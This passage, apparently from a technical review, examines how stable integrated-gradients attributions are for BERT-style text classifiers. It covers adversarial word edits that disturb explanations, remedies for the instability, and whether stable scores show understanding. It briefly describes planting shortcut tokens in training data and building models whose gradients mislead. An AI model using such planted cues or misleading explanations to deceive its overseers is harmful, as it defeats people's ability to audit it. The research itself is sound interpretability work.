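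The researchers knew about the problem with meaning, and some of their replies are stronger than others. Sinha and colleagues point out that the edits their search selected were more fluent than the average candidate. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the selected edits had an average perplexity of 287, compared with 353 for all candidates, but the original sentences averaged 131.

Yang and colleagues asked four postgraduates to rate how similar each edited text was in meaning to the original, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). For integrated gradients with BERT on SST-2, the average was 2.75 with one word replaced, 2.47 with two and 2.21 with three. Their conclusion that the edits keep the meaning unchanged is roughly right for one replacement, where at most a quarter of the ratings can have been below "high", but less so for three, where at least about 40 percent must have been below "high". They advise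 limiting the number of replacements for this reason.

Ivankay and colleagues responded by including the size of the edit in their measure and making the edits more fluent. But a fluent edit can still change the meaning. "Playoffs" fits where "week" was, and "steelers" where "streak" was, but neither is a synonym for the word it replaced, and both are strong evidence for the category "Sports". Atmakuri and colleagues also tried letting BERT fill in a masked word, but rejected the idea because the suggestions fitted the sentence but were often completely unrelated to the original word.

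Whether this objection matters depends on what the test is for. The more fluent search shows that someone could deceive a reader who never sees the original headline, since that reader has no reason to suspect "steelers". Proving that the attribution method is unreliable also requires the edited text to give the classifier the same evidence as the original. The one-word edits that human raters approved come closest to meeting this condition. They support a drop to about 0.7 on short sentences, a real effect but smaller than the most striking examples suggest.

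Some later work extends these tests without repeating them exactly. The 2023 search by Burger and colleagues targets LIME, so it can't confirm the numbers for integrated gradients. Ivánkay's doctoral thesis, *Estimating and Improving the Robustness of Attributions in Text* (2023), reports that small edits also disturb attributions in medical text classifiers, on three biomedical datasets. Preserving meaning is harder in medical text, because replacing a term with a near-synonym can change the diagnosis.

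## Does instability come from the method or the model, and can either be made steadier?

Much of the instability seems to come from the model, but the settings of the attribution method can add to it. Integrated gradients is deterministic, so if its scores change after a typo, the network's outputs or gradients along the path must have changed too. Researchers disagree about whether those changes mean that the classifier now relies on other words or come from blended embeddings and lengthened baselines that have little to do with how it handles real text. They have proposed remedies for both the method and the model, but have tested several of the most promising ones only on images.

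### Two readings of the same change

Most evaluators treat unstable scores as a defect of the explanation method, but Marjanović and colleagues think they can also be a sign of an unstable model. Editing the text tests how easily the model's behaviour changes, as does switching off random parts of the network. Shifting scores may therefore mean that a text lies close to the boundary between two classes, even when the classifier assigns its prediction a high probability.

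Their best evidence is that different models had different weak spots, such as mask tokens for ELECTRA and unknown tokens for RoBERTa. Both make sense given how the models work. During ELECTRA's first stage of training, the part that developers later keep never saw a mask token. RoBERTa's tokenizer can break any text into known pieces, so it almost never uses an unknown token. Neither fact involves integrated gradients. However, the comparison is between kinds of noise, averaged over many texts. It doesn't show that unstable scores on a particular review make its label more likely to be wrong, which a user would need to know before treating instability as a warning sign.

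In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) go further, treating attributions as facts about a model's behaviour and writing that a model with "brittle attribution can never be trusted". That seems too strong. Explanations of the decision tree from the first section have to differ on either side of a threshold, and nobody would call the tree untrustworthy for that reason alone.

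### How to tell them apart

One practical test is to compare the change in the attribution with two measures that don't depend on gradients: the change in the class scores, and the effect of deleting each word, measured before and after the edit. The table makes this comparison for "a touching film" and "a touchnig film", using the same toy classifier and all-zero baseline as before.

| Word | Integrated gradients, before | After | Drop on deletion, before | After |
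|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.037 |
| touching / touchnig | 0.331 | 0.134 | 0.285 | 0.123 |
| film | 0.066 | 0.090 | 0.031 | 0.079 |

Both measures move in the same direction for every word, which suggests that the attribution changed because the classifier's behaviour changed. After the typo, deleting "film" lowers the probability by more than it did before, because the classifier is less certain and has less other evidence.

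The filler baseline from the earlier section gives a different result, with "touchnig" scoring −0.049. Deleting the word still lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.123, so the word still pushes the classifier towards "positive". The negative score comes from the longer baseline, so the cause here is the method.

An edit can leave the class scores steady while changing how they depend on the words. In the earlier example with the raw score v + u₁v + u₂, the edit left the raw score at 1, but the unedited word's attribution fell from 0.75 to 0.5. Deleting that word lowers the raw score by 1 before the edit and by only 0.5 after it, so the drop in attribution correctly reflects the word's smaller effect.

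If a small edit changes the attribution but not the class scores or the deletion effects, the method is the most likely source of the instability. The model may still be responsible, because deletion can miss a shift in reliance between redundant words, such as those in "beautiful and lovely". Deleting both words together, as well as each alone, would help with such cases.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, deletion was less steady than integrated gradients, even though it uses only the classifier's outputs on actual texts, with no gradients or blended embeddings. This suggests that removing gradients and blends from the method wouldn't remove most of the instability, although the comparison isn't paired because each method faced its own worst edits.

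### Adding noise after the model

Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to separate the two causes by adding random noise in one of two places. Noise in the word embeddings passes through the classifier before it reaches the explanation method, whereas noise in the output probabilities affects only the explanation method. They tested LIME and two ways of estimating Shapley values on BERT and two older kinds of network, using four datasets.

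As the noise in the embeddings increased, the Kendall correlation between the explanations before and after adding noise fell clearly. The correlation stayed the same at every level of noise in the output probabilities. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model is probably the main source of fragile explanations.

The second half of this result may be less informative than it looks. The noise formula has one value per class, not one per text. LIME runs the classifier on many shortened versions of a text. If every version gets the same noise, the formula adds the same amount to a class's probability each time and divides by the same number. As long as that number is positive, every word's score grows or shrinks by the same factor and the ranking can't change. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 1, as wide as the range of a probability, and separate noise of that size on each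 shortened text would surely have disturbed the rankings. So the experiment may show little more than that these methods are insensitive to rescaling. It also didn't include integrated gradients, which could be unstable for reasons LIME doesn't share, such as its path and baseline.

### Retraining from another random start

Attributions can change a good deal even when the text stays the same. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random starting values of their final layers. They trained 16 pairs, using BERT and three related models on four datasets: financial headlines, SST-2, IMDb and short biographies.

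The two classifiers in a pair gave the same label to the vast majority of texts. On those texts, the researchers compared the top-scoring quarter of tokens for each classifier. For integrated gradients, the average Jaccard index was 0.56, meaning the two lists shared about 72 percent of their tokens, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. The index ranged from 0.35 for RoBERTa on headlines to 0.82 for DistilBERT on IMDb.

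A team that retrains its classifier every month can therefore expect more than a quarter of the top tokens to change each time, even on texts whose label stays the same. If an edit such as a typo changes the scores less than retraining does, retraining is a bigger obstacle to relying on them.

Zafar and colleagues present this as a test of implementation invariance, but that axiom covers only networks that give the same output for every input. Two classifiers that agree on the labels of test reviews may still differ in their confidence, on other texts, and on the blends along the path. Because integrated gradients satisfies the axiom, different scores prove that the two networks compute different functions, so the variation comes from the models. Zafar and colleagues suggest redundancy in the text as one cause. If a review praises a film in five different words, one classifier can rely on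 two of them and the other on the remaining three.

Their second result raises more concern about the method. They compared each trained classifier with a copy whose final layers had random, untrained values. One would expect much less agreement, but the average index for integrated gradients was still 0.50. For SHAP, the average was 0.65 between two trained classifiers and 0.29 between a trained classifier and its randomized copy.

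Two features of the test probably explain some of this. The copy was untrained only in its final layers and kept everything below them. Zafar and colleagues also used the length of each token's vector of scores, which has no sign. If random final layers turned all the evidence for "positive" into evidence for "negative", every signed score would reverse but every length would stay the same. (They did try combining the numbers with their signs. In most cases, they then had to remove many more of the supposedly important tokens before the prediction changed.)

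Averaging the logits of several separately trained classifiers can reduce the variation between retrained models. The linearity axiom makes the scores for the averaged logit equal to the averages of the individual scores, so quirks of a single training run partly cancel. With five runs that vary independently, the random variation falls by 55 percent. Each prediction then takes five times the computation, and the explanation describes the group of classifiers rather than any one of them. How much averaging would help against typos is an open question.

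### Training the model to resist edits

An obvious way to steady the model is to train it on edited texts, and Sinha and colleagues included such a model in their tests. They ran a program that searches for synonym replacements that change a classifier's label, then retrained BERT on the results. They used all the training examples for SST-2 and 10,000 for each of the other two datasets.

The training seems to have steadied the predictions. With four words replaced in SST-2 sentences, the retrained BERT's average confidence fell from 0.97 to 0.91, while DistilBERT's fell from 0.97 to 0.82. But the retrained BERT's attributions were less steady than those of DistilBERT and RoBERTa. When the search replaced under 10 percent of the words, its rank correlation for integrated gradients was 0.53 on SST-2, compared with 0.65 for DistilBERT and 0.64 for RoBERTa. On AG News it was 0.38, compared with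 0.81 and 0.73, and even random replacements lowered it to 0.63.

Sinha and colleagues give no results for an ordinary BERT, so their results don't show whether the training made the attributions worse or BERT was less steady to begin with. Completeness suggests why the training might not help. Suppose a typo lowers one word's score by 0.2, but the classifier has learned to keep its output the same. If the baseline output is also unchanged, the other words' scores must rise by 0.2 in total. A classifier that compensates for damaged words keeps its prediction steady by relying more on the undamaged ones, so its attributions should change.

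(Training can also do the opposite of what these researchers want, since a developer can build a model whose gradients mislead while its predictions hold.)

Chen and colleagues instead put the attributions into the training objective. Ordinary training minimises a loss ℓ, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. They add a penalty:

ℓ(x) + λ × max over x̃ near x of Σᵢ |IGᵢ(x → x̃)|

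Here IG(x → x̃) is the set of integrated gradients scores for the loss, with the original input x as the baseline and a slightly altered version x̃ as the endpoint. By completeness, these scores add up to the change in the loss. The penalty adds their absolute values instead, so positive and negative scores can't cancel. If an alteration raises the loss by 0.5 through one pixel and lowers it by 0.5 through another, the loss doesn't change but the penalty is 1. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. Each training step searches for the altered version with the largest penalty, then adjusts the network to reduce it.

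If the penalty used the plain sum instead of the sizes, with λ = 1, the objective would reduce to the largest loss near x. Minimizing this loss is a well-known way to train networks whose predictions resist attack. Chen and colleagues prove that the two versions of the objective coincide for networks with one layer and the usual losses, so training for steady predictions also trains for steady attributions. In deeper networks, one can be steady without the other, as may have happened in the retrained BERT.

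The researchers tested the method on four image datasets, using Ghorbani and colleagues' search for changes that disturb the attribution. The table shows results for the variant that combines the penalty with the training for steady predictions. Overlap is the share of the most important pixels that remain among the most important under attack.

| Images | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with penalty | Overlap, ordinary training | Overlap, steady predictions only | Overlap, with penalty |
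|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2% | 98.3% | 47% | 63% | 72% |
| Clothing | 90.9% | 85.4% | 39% | 46% | 72% |
| Traffic signs | 98.6% | 95.7% | 54% | 69% | 74% |
| Flowers | 86.8% | 82.4% | 8% | 56% | 66% |

The attributions became much steadier. For flowers and traffic signs, most of the improvement came from training only for steady predictions, which makes the retrained BERT's poor results more surprising. One likely reason for the difference is that an altered image stays very close to the original, while replacing a word moves the input much further in embedding space.

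For clothing, the error rate rose from 9.1 to 14.6 percent, or about 60 percent more mistakes, though Chen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy very small. A developer might well prefer the ordinary network despite its unstable attributions.

To apply this to text, the search would have to use a list of permitted edits instead of a small distance. A typo that changes the number of tokens also leaves no straight line from x to x̃. The training requires second derivatives, and Chen and colleagues found that it became very unstable as networks got deeper. When training on the digits ended, the penalty was still 10 to 20 times the ordinary loss. Liu and Avci did calculate integrated gradients while training their toxicity classifier, so that part is feasible for text. However, they only had to push the scores of certain words towards zero, which is easier than keeping all scores steady under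 every permitted edit.

### Misspelt training text and spelling correction

For typos, the simplest version of this idea is to train on misspelt text. Marjanović and colleagues suspect that messy training text helps a model find the important words, but they left its effect on stability for future work. The training should make the network treat the pieces of "touchnig" more like "touching", which would reduce the shift at its source. It might also teach the network to rely on neighbouring words, with the result just described.

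Correcting the spelling before the text reaches the classifier avoids the problem more directly. If a program turns "touchnig" back into "touching", the classifier receives the original tokens, and integrated gradients returns the original scores. The classifier also has to base its decision on the corrected text, because the scores only explain the decision made on that text.

Spelling correction can remove clues to the right label. In HateXplain, for example, Marjanović and colleagues found spellings such as "h0e" in two of the three classes but not in the neutral one. A correction program could also turn an unusual name into a common word, or miss "form" typed for "from". Nobody seems to have measured how much correction steadies attributions, though the protocol from the earlier section would need only one extra step to do it.

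### Averaging over noisy copies

Of the remedies that change the method rather than the model, SmoothGrad is the oldest in use on text. It averages gradients over noisy copies of the embeddings, which is the same as taking the gradient of a blurred network, whose output at each point is the average of the original network's outputs nearby. Myana and colleagues note that blurring limits how fast the gradient can change, and that this limit is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling σ therefore halves the limit on L, the curvature that determines how far an unedited word's score can move.

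However, the scores now describe the blurred network. With enough noise, any classifier looks smooth, and the scores stop reflecting what is distinctive about the one in use. Marjanović and colleagues saw something similar. SmoothGrad was steady under most kinds of noise, but it showed none of the patterns that revealed each model's weak spots under the other methods.

Tests on text also suggest that SmoothGrad is less faithful than integrated gradients. Zafar and colleagues replaced tokens with the unknown token, starting with the highest-scoring, until the predicted label changed. For BERT on SST-2, this took 38 percent of the tokens with integrated gradients, 46 percent with SmoothGrad and 61 percent with random scores. Integrated gradients needed fewer tokens in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. SmoothGrad isn't reliably steadier either, since it did worse than integrated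 gradients in Yang and colleagues' tests.

These text studies averaged plain gradients. Integrated gradients can also be averaged over noisy copies of the input, but 50 copies with 200 steps each require 10,000 gradient calculations per text.

Softplus, the rounded version of ReLU, serves the same purpose without random noise. The user replaces ReLU with low-β softplus in a copy of the network, then calculates the attribution on that copy. Again, the scores are for a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction. BERT uses GELU, so the method would need adapting.

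### Giving less weight to the flat part of the path

Another group of remedies changes how much each part of the path counts. When a classifier is confident, its output often rises steeply early in the path and then levels off. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) calculated attributions separately for the steep and flat parts, using an image classifier. The two sets of attributions were very different. Those from the flat part looked much noisier, and the ordinary scores, which cover the whole path, resembled them more than those from the steep part.

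The flat part can dominate the scores even though the output hardly changes there. Completeness requires only that the scores from each part add up to the rise over that part, and large scores with opposite signs can add up to very little. Suppose the output rises by 0.90 over the steep part and 0.05 over the flat part. Two inputs could score 0.50 and 0.40 over the steep part, and 1.00 and −0.95 over the flat part, for full scores of 1.50 and −0.55. Dropping the flat part would lose only 0.05 of the total and leave two sensible positive scores.

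*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives more weight to the points where the logit changes fastest. In one of its image examples, the gradient 2 percent of the way from the baseline (α = 0.02) gave an excellent explanation on its own.

This example is encouraging, but the same approach could cause problems for text. At 2 percent of the way from a zero baseline, every embedding is almost zero and the input resembles no real sentence. In left-to-right language models, giving more weight to that part of the path would also worsen the bias towards the first few tokens that *Jacobian Scopes* reported. Words that matter only in combination would get too little credit, because a product such as uv reaches only a quarter of its full size halfway along the path. The method might work better with a mask baseline, but both papers worked with images.

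### Entropy-regularised weights

Myana and colleagues (2026) report by far the largest gain in stability. Their method follows the usual path, but at each step it takes the rise in the output and divides it among the inputs with these weights:

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient for input i at that point, and τ is the temperature. A low τ assigns nearly all of the rise to the inputs with the largest gradients, and a high τ divides it almost equally. The weights always add to 1, so completeness holds.

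This form lets them split the effect of an edit into two terms. The model-response term is the change in the output's rise, multiplied by the old weights. The weight-variation term is the change in the weights, multiplied by the old rise. For example, suppose the output rises by 0.10 at one step and a word's weight is 0.3, so the word gets 0.030. After an edit, the rise is 0.08 and the weight is 0.4, so it gets 0.032. The model response is −0.02 × 0.3 = −0.006, and the weight variation is 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.010. (The remaining −0.002 is the product of the two changes. Myana and colleagues leave it out because they assume a tiny edit, which a typo in embedding space usually isn't.)

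Myana and colleagues prove an upper limit for each term. The limit on the model response doesn't depend on τ, while the limit on the weight variation is proportional to 1/(2τ). Raising τ therefore steadies the weights without hiding changes in the output. Both terms depend on the model, since the weights move because the network's gradients move, so the two terms don't separate the model's share of the instability from the method's. Myana and colleagues regard both terms as informative.

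They tested eleven image classifiers on two sets of photographs and reported attributions about 47 times steadier, on average, than those of the next-best method. Each step of their method takes about 25 percent longer than a step of integrated gradients. In tests that rank pixels by score and then reveal or remove them, it was about as faithful as the strongest alternative.

The figure of 47 depends heavily on how stability was measured. Two of the three measures record the absolute change in the scores, so dividing every score by 1,000 would make any method look 1,000 times steadier. Spreading credit evenly also makes a method look steadier, because a total of 1 divided equally among the roughly 150,000 numbers in a typical image gives a vector of scores with a Euclidean length of only 0.0026. The third measure divides by the size of the attribution. On that measure, the method was still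 clearly steadier, by a factor of 1.4 to 13 over the next best method across six classifiers and 4 to 84 over integrated gradients. None of the three measures compares ranks, and a tiny change can reorder scores that are nearly equal.

The formula also has problems with text that the image tests couldn't show. An input with no effect on the output has a gradient of 0, but its weight is exp(0) = 1, so it still gets some credit. This violates the dummy axiom. In a classifier that adds up the word embeddings, the gradient is the same at every position, so every token gets the same score. In "a touching film", each word would get 0.144. Those scores would be very steady but useless for telling which words mattered. BERT's gradients do differ between positions, but the τ of 3 that worked for images might be far too high for them. If every gradient were below 0.1, the weights would differ by at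 most about 0.3 percent.

Within one step, the method also gives every input a score with the same sign, so if the output rises all along the path, no word can count against the prediction. In a film review with one complaint, this would hide the complaint's effect, which a reader might want to see. Myana and colleagues tried a version that restores the sign of each gradient. On the measure that allows for size, its instability on one network was 41.6, worse than the 30.3 for plain integrated gradients, though it was still steadier than plain integrated gradients on the other five. Much of the unsigned method's stability seems to come from ignoring the direction of each input's effect. Restoring the signs also means the weights no longer add up to 1, so completeness fails.

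### Scoring sentences instead of words

The user can also choose less detailed explanations. *More Than Words* (2021) argues for explaining text classifiers with scores for whole sentences. With integrated gradients, this only requires adding up the token scores in each sentence, because the sums preserve completeness.

When scores are summed over each sentence, credit that moves between words in the same sentence cancels out. In the example where an edit moved an unedited word from 0.75 to 0.5, the edited word gained the missing 0.25. If both words are in one sentence, its score is 1 before and after. It also no longer matters whether the user adds up the pieces of "touchnig" before comparing words, since they all go into the same sum. Sentence scores still change when credit moves between sentences or when the total changes. If the typo in "a touchnig film" occurs in a longer review, the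 sentence containing it still loses much of its score.

Some of the apparent gain in stability from ranking sentences instead of words arises only because there are fewer sentences, and a fair comparison has to allow for this. On average, two unrelated rankings of a 200-word review share 1.5 percent of their top three words, but if the review has ten sentences, they share 30 percent of their top three sentences.

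Scoring sentences instead of words loses detail, and how much that matters depends on the text. In a long review, it may be enough to know that the classifier relied on the sentence about the acting, and a reader can judge a whole sentence more easily than a highlighted "its". An auditor who suspects that the classifier reacts to the word "gay" still needs word scores. Texts in SST-2 are single sentences, so a sentence score is just the output minus the baseline output and doesn't show which part of the text mattered.

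## What does stability show about a model's understanding?

Stable attributions are weak evidence that a classifier understands its text, because a classifier that ignores most of the words can have very stable scores. Unstable attributions are weak evidence that it doesn't, because a good classifier may have to rely on other words when a typo damages one. The idea that stability and understanding go together is still tempting, and the argument for it runs roughly like this:

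1. A model that understands a text has the same reasons for its decision when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.
2. An attribution reports the model's reasons.
3. So stable attributions show understanding, and unstable ones show its absence.

"Understanding" has no agreed test. As a modest working definition, a classifier understands a text if it uses evidence relevant to the label and changes its label when the meaning changes in a way that matters.

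Even if both premises were true, only half of the conclusion would follow. If every model that understands has stable attributions, then a model with unstable attributions doesn't understand. But models that don't understand could have stable attributions too, so stable attributions wouldn't show that a model understands.

### Same meaning, same label, different reasons

Even for people, it is doubtful that the same meaning calls for the same reasons. Someone who reads "a touchnig film" may use the word "film" to work out that the writer meant "touching". Their verdict still rests on "touching", but "film" played a larger part in reaching it than it would have without the typo. If a classifier does the same, as suggested earlier, the score of "film" may rise, because integrated gradients can't separate how much a word helps the model recognise another word from how much it counts as evidence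 about the film.

Redundant evidence causes a similar problem. If a review calls a film "touching", "superb" and "beautifully acted", a classifier can reasonably rely more on "superb" after a typo in "touching".

Treating unstable scores as unfaithful requires the assumption, described in the first section, that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg set out this assumption because they think other researchers rely on it, and they leave the debate about its merits for later. They also consider it more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since one counterexample is enough to disprove it, but proving it might require checking every possible input. So even someone who accepts the assumption can't treat a run of stable scores as proof that the explanations are faithful.

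The decision tree from the first section is one counterexample to the assumption, and a simple function gives another. Suppose a classifier's raw score is max(u, v), the larger of two words' contributions, and the baseline is zero. If u = 1.01 and v = 1, integrated gradients gives 1.01 to the first word and 0 to the second. If an edit lowers u to 0.99, the first word gets 0 and the second gets 1. All the credit moves to the second word, although the input and output barely change. Both sets of scores are right, because the output equals the first word's contribution before the edit and the second word's after it.

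Jacovi and Goldberg prefer measuring degrees of faithfulness to classifying a method as faithful or not. They suggest that an explanation might be faithful enough for one task, or for one neighbourhood of similar inputs. On this view, stable scores across 20 misspelt copies of a review are useful because they suggest that the explanation isn't peculiar to one spelling, but they don't show whether the classifier based its prediction on good evidence.

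### Four combinations

Stability and a sound basis can occur together or separately. "Sound" here means that the evidence the model uses really bears on the label.

| | Sound basis | Unsound basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stable scores | A review classifier relies on "touching", which keeps the top score when someone misspells "film" | A question classifier treats "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, whatever typos occur in the other words |
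| Unstable scores | A typo damages "touching", and the classifier relies on "superb" instead | A question-answering model accepts meaningless fragments of a question, and the top score jumps from word to word |

Sundararajan and colleagues trained the "charles" classifier but didn't test the stability of its scores. Still, there is no obvious reason why a typo in "minutes" would stop the classifier from using the name in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish". A developer who checked only for stability would probably approve this classifier.

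An extreme version is a classifier that looks only at the first word. Integrated gradients gives every other word a score of 0, as the dummy axiom requires. A typo in a later word changes nothing. A typo in the first word may change its score, but it is still the only word with one, so the Pearson correlation stays at 1 as long as the score stays on the same side of zero. This classifier would beat BERT on any stability test while knowing almost nothing about films. (An explanation method that always marked the first word would be just as stable, whatever the classifier did.)

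It can also be hard to tell from the scores alone whether a basis is sound. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the label but still help a model predict it. Suppose a reviewer called Kim uses the word "beautiful" in every review, good or bad. A classifier that adds 2 for "beautiful" should subtract 2 when Kim's name appears, because Kim's use of the word doesn't indicate a good review. Integrated gradients would then give "Kim" a score of −2. An auditor might mistake this for prejudice against Kim, when it correctly offsets the points added for "beautiful".

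### Questions that a model hardly reads

Integrated gradients has helped to show how much of a text some models ignore. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta et al., 2018) applied it to three question-answering networks, one each for images, tables and passages of text. When asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building" about one image, the image network correctly answered "very", but most of the words in the question had scores close to zero. To check that these words had little effect on the answer, the researchers changed some of them. When they replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", the network still answered "very".

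"Did the Model Understand the Question?" calls this failure overstability, meaning that the answer stays the same after an edit that should change it. The paper measures overstability by deleting every word from the questions except those that most often had the top score, then recording the accuracy. With only the word "color" left, the image network kept more than half of its original accuracy of 61.1 percent.

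That result is weaker evidence of poor language use than it seems, because the network kept 44.3 percent of its original accuracy with no question at all. Most of the remaining accuracy therefore comes from guessing a likely answer from the image, and the word "color" adds only a little. The researchers got stronger evidence by replacing the subject of each question with an unrelated noun such as "tweet" or "childhood", chosen because it consistently had low scores. The network still gave the same answer to 75.6 percent of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

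For the question "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the table network selected the operation "first", which picks the first row of the table. The answer was right only because the table happened to list nations in order of rank. On altered versions of the tables, the network's accuracy fell from 33.5 to 23 percent.

A model that ignores a word won't respond to a typo in it either, so overstability can make attributions look better on a stability test. A score that barely moves might mean that the classifier recognised the misspelt word or that it never used the word.

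### Shuffled and stripped text

Two other groups tested predictions on text that had lost its meaning. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a text, stopping before the prediction changed. They tested a network that answers questions about a passage, a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, and the same network for answering questions about images that Mudrakarta and colleagues studied. The remaining text averaged about two words. For example, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", and the network still gave the correct answer, while its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

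When people saw only the shortened versions of the passage questions, their score for matching the correct answer fell from 81 to 32. They also had almost no preference between the shortened questions and ones with words removed at random, so the remaining words didn't look especially important to them.

The scores were also unstable. Feng and colleagues scored words by deletion, and in one question (the example in the bottom-right cell of the table) "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one more word was deleted, though the answer stayed the same. In such cases, unstable scores do accompany a poor basis for the answer, but the fragments are needed to show that the basis is poor.

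Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, shuffled the words within sentences. Crowd workers judged 94 percent of a sample of the shuffled sentences meaningless. But RoBERTa kept its label for 85 percent of film-review sentences (chance would give 50 percent) and for 79 percent of examples in a test of whether one sentence follows from another (chance would give 33 percent).

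Ignoring word order is a crude way to classify film reviews, but it often works, so the film-review result is less damning than it looks. Anyone who sees "beautiful" and "touching" in a jumble of words can guess that the review was positive. The toy classifier for "a touching film" adds up its words' contributions, so shuffling the words changes neither its output nor their scores.

It is harder to excuse in the test of whether one sentence follows from another, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words. People who tried this task on damaged examples were right only 35 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent on intact ones. (The damaged examples included deletions and replacements as well as shuffled sentences.)

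Gupta and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on only shuffled text and tested it on normal sentences. It reached 92.0 percent accuracy on film reviews, compared with 94.0 percent after ordinary training. So a classifier needs very little knowledge of word order to be accurate on this dataset, and stable attributions on it wouldn't show that the classifier has such knowledge.

These experiments are limited because an ordinary classifier must output one of its labels even when the text is nonsense, so keeping the old label may be no less reasonable than switching to another. The high confidence is more worrying, because the classifier could spread its probability evenly across the labels, yet RoBERTa's average confidence on the damaged film reviews was 99 percent.

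### What changed with later models

BERT did only slightly better than older networks. Averaged over the different kinds of damage, it kept its label on 67 percent of the sentence-pair examples, compared with 74 percent for an older network without BERT's pretraining (lower is better). RoBERTa kept its label on 72 percent, and larger versions of both models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

Targeted training had a much bigger effect. Gupta and colleagues added a class called "invalid" and trained RoBERTa to use it for damaged text. It recognised 96 percent of damaged film-review sentences, and its accuracy on normal ones fell by only about one percentage point. Feng and colleagues had earlier trained their networks to be uncertain about shortened texts. After this training, the shortest version of a passage question that kept the network's answer averaged 5.0 words, up from 2.3, but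 image questions still shrank to fewer than three.

A more recent result suggests that the way a model becomes a classifier matters. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) compared two versions of Google's Gemma-2b on damaged film reviews. One was further trained on labelled reviews, and the other was trained to follow instructions in general. They counted a text as abnormal if it was less predictable to the model than 99 percent of the original reviews. When they masked the highest-scoring words, 93 to 99 percent of the texts were abnormal for the instruction-following version, depending on the attribution method, compared with at most 0.5 percent for the version trained on reviews.

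So the instruction-following model did detect that something was wrong with the text. It might still label a damaged review, since a model can confidently classify a text that it finds surprising. The older results are also weak evidence about the language models of 2026, which are far larger and were trained very differently. Researchers would have to repeat the experiments on them.

### Edits that should change the answer

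A stability test uses only edits that preserve the meaning. Adding edits that change the meaning would expose a classifier that uses only the first word. Changing "now" to "not" in "the plot is now clear" replaces one letter, just as changing "nature" to "natuke" does, but it reverses the meaning. A good classifier should then lower its probability of "positive", and the attributions should change too, so stable scores would be a fault here.

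The two kinds of edit work best in pairs of about the same size. For "a touching film", one edit could be the typo "touchnig" and the other the replacement "tiresome". A classifier that uses the word properly should keep its label after the typo and change it after the replacement. If neither edit changes the label, the classifier is probably ignoring the word. If both do, it may be using the word but not recognising the misspelling. Only the first pattern supports a claim about understanding, and that claim is limited to that word in that sentence.

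These tests rely on people to say when the answer should change, which is reasonable because people know what the sentences mean. However, Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using human judgement to decide whether an explanation is faithful. If people already understood how the model worked, they wouldn't need the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that their question classifier's scores largely agree with handwritten rules, such as "how many" indicating a number. That agreement makes the scores plausible, but it can't establish that they are faithful.

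### Planted cues

Researchers can test attributions without asking people by giving the classifier a cue that it must use. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, invented tokens absent from their data and inserted them into extra training examples. In the simplest version, one token always meant the first label and another the second. In a harder version, both tokens appeared and their order determined the label.

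Two checks confirmed that the classifier had learned the cue. On new texts that all contained the cue, BERT was right at least 99.7 percent of the time, while a BERT trained on the original data was right 50 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. A faithful method should therefore give the planted tokens the highest scores. The researchers also tried test texts in which the cue contradicted the original label, to rule out the other words as the reason for the answer, and got very similar results.

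The table shows the percentage of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, meaning first for a single token and in the top two for a pair. All results are for BERT.

| Method | Single token, SST-2 | Single token, IMDb | Ordered pair, SST-2 | Ordered pair, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline, logit | 29 | 59 | 31 | 50 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline, logit | 79 | 28 | 14 | 27 |
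| Integrated gradients, mask baseline, logit | 71 | 99 | 71 | 61 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline, probability | 48 | 80 | 56 | 48 |
| LIME, best version | 98 | 99 | 77 | 71 |
| Length of the plain gradient | 99 | 99 | 100 | 96 |

Integrated gradients performed best overall with the mask baseline and the logit, but even with these settings it failed to rank the single planted token first in 29 percent of the short reviews. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference, which suggests that the numerical approximation isn't the cause. Marjanović and colleagues had found integrated gradients the most stable of their four methods on BERT under small amounts of noise, so a comparatively stable method can still often fail to rank the decisive word first.

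These figures don't show how well the method works in general. On an LSTM, an older kind of network, integrated gradients found the single planted token in at least 99 percent of texts when it explained the logit. The results also come from one training run per classifier, and the planted tokens are less subtle than most natural cues. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients and gradient times input gave identical results in all nine tests on BERT, for either target and any number of steps. Bastings and colleagues take this to mean that extra steps add nothing, but the exact agreement might also come from how BERT handles embeddings that shrink towards zero.

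The length of the plain gradient did best, although it can't show whether a word counted for or against a label. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether BERT relies on a suspicious word.

### Fluent counterfactuals

Testing attributions with planted cues requires training a new classifier. To test attributions on an existing one, researchers usually delete or mask the highest-scoring words and check whether the output changes, but it may change simply because the text is damaged. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh instead trained a second language model, the editor, to rewrite those words so that the sentence stays natural but fits a different label. The rewritten text is called a counterfactual.

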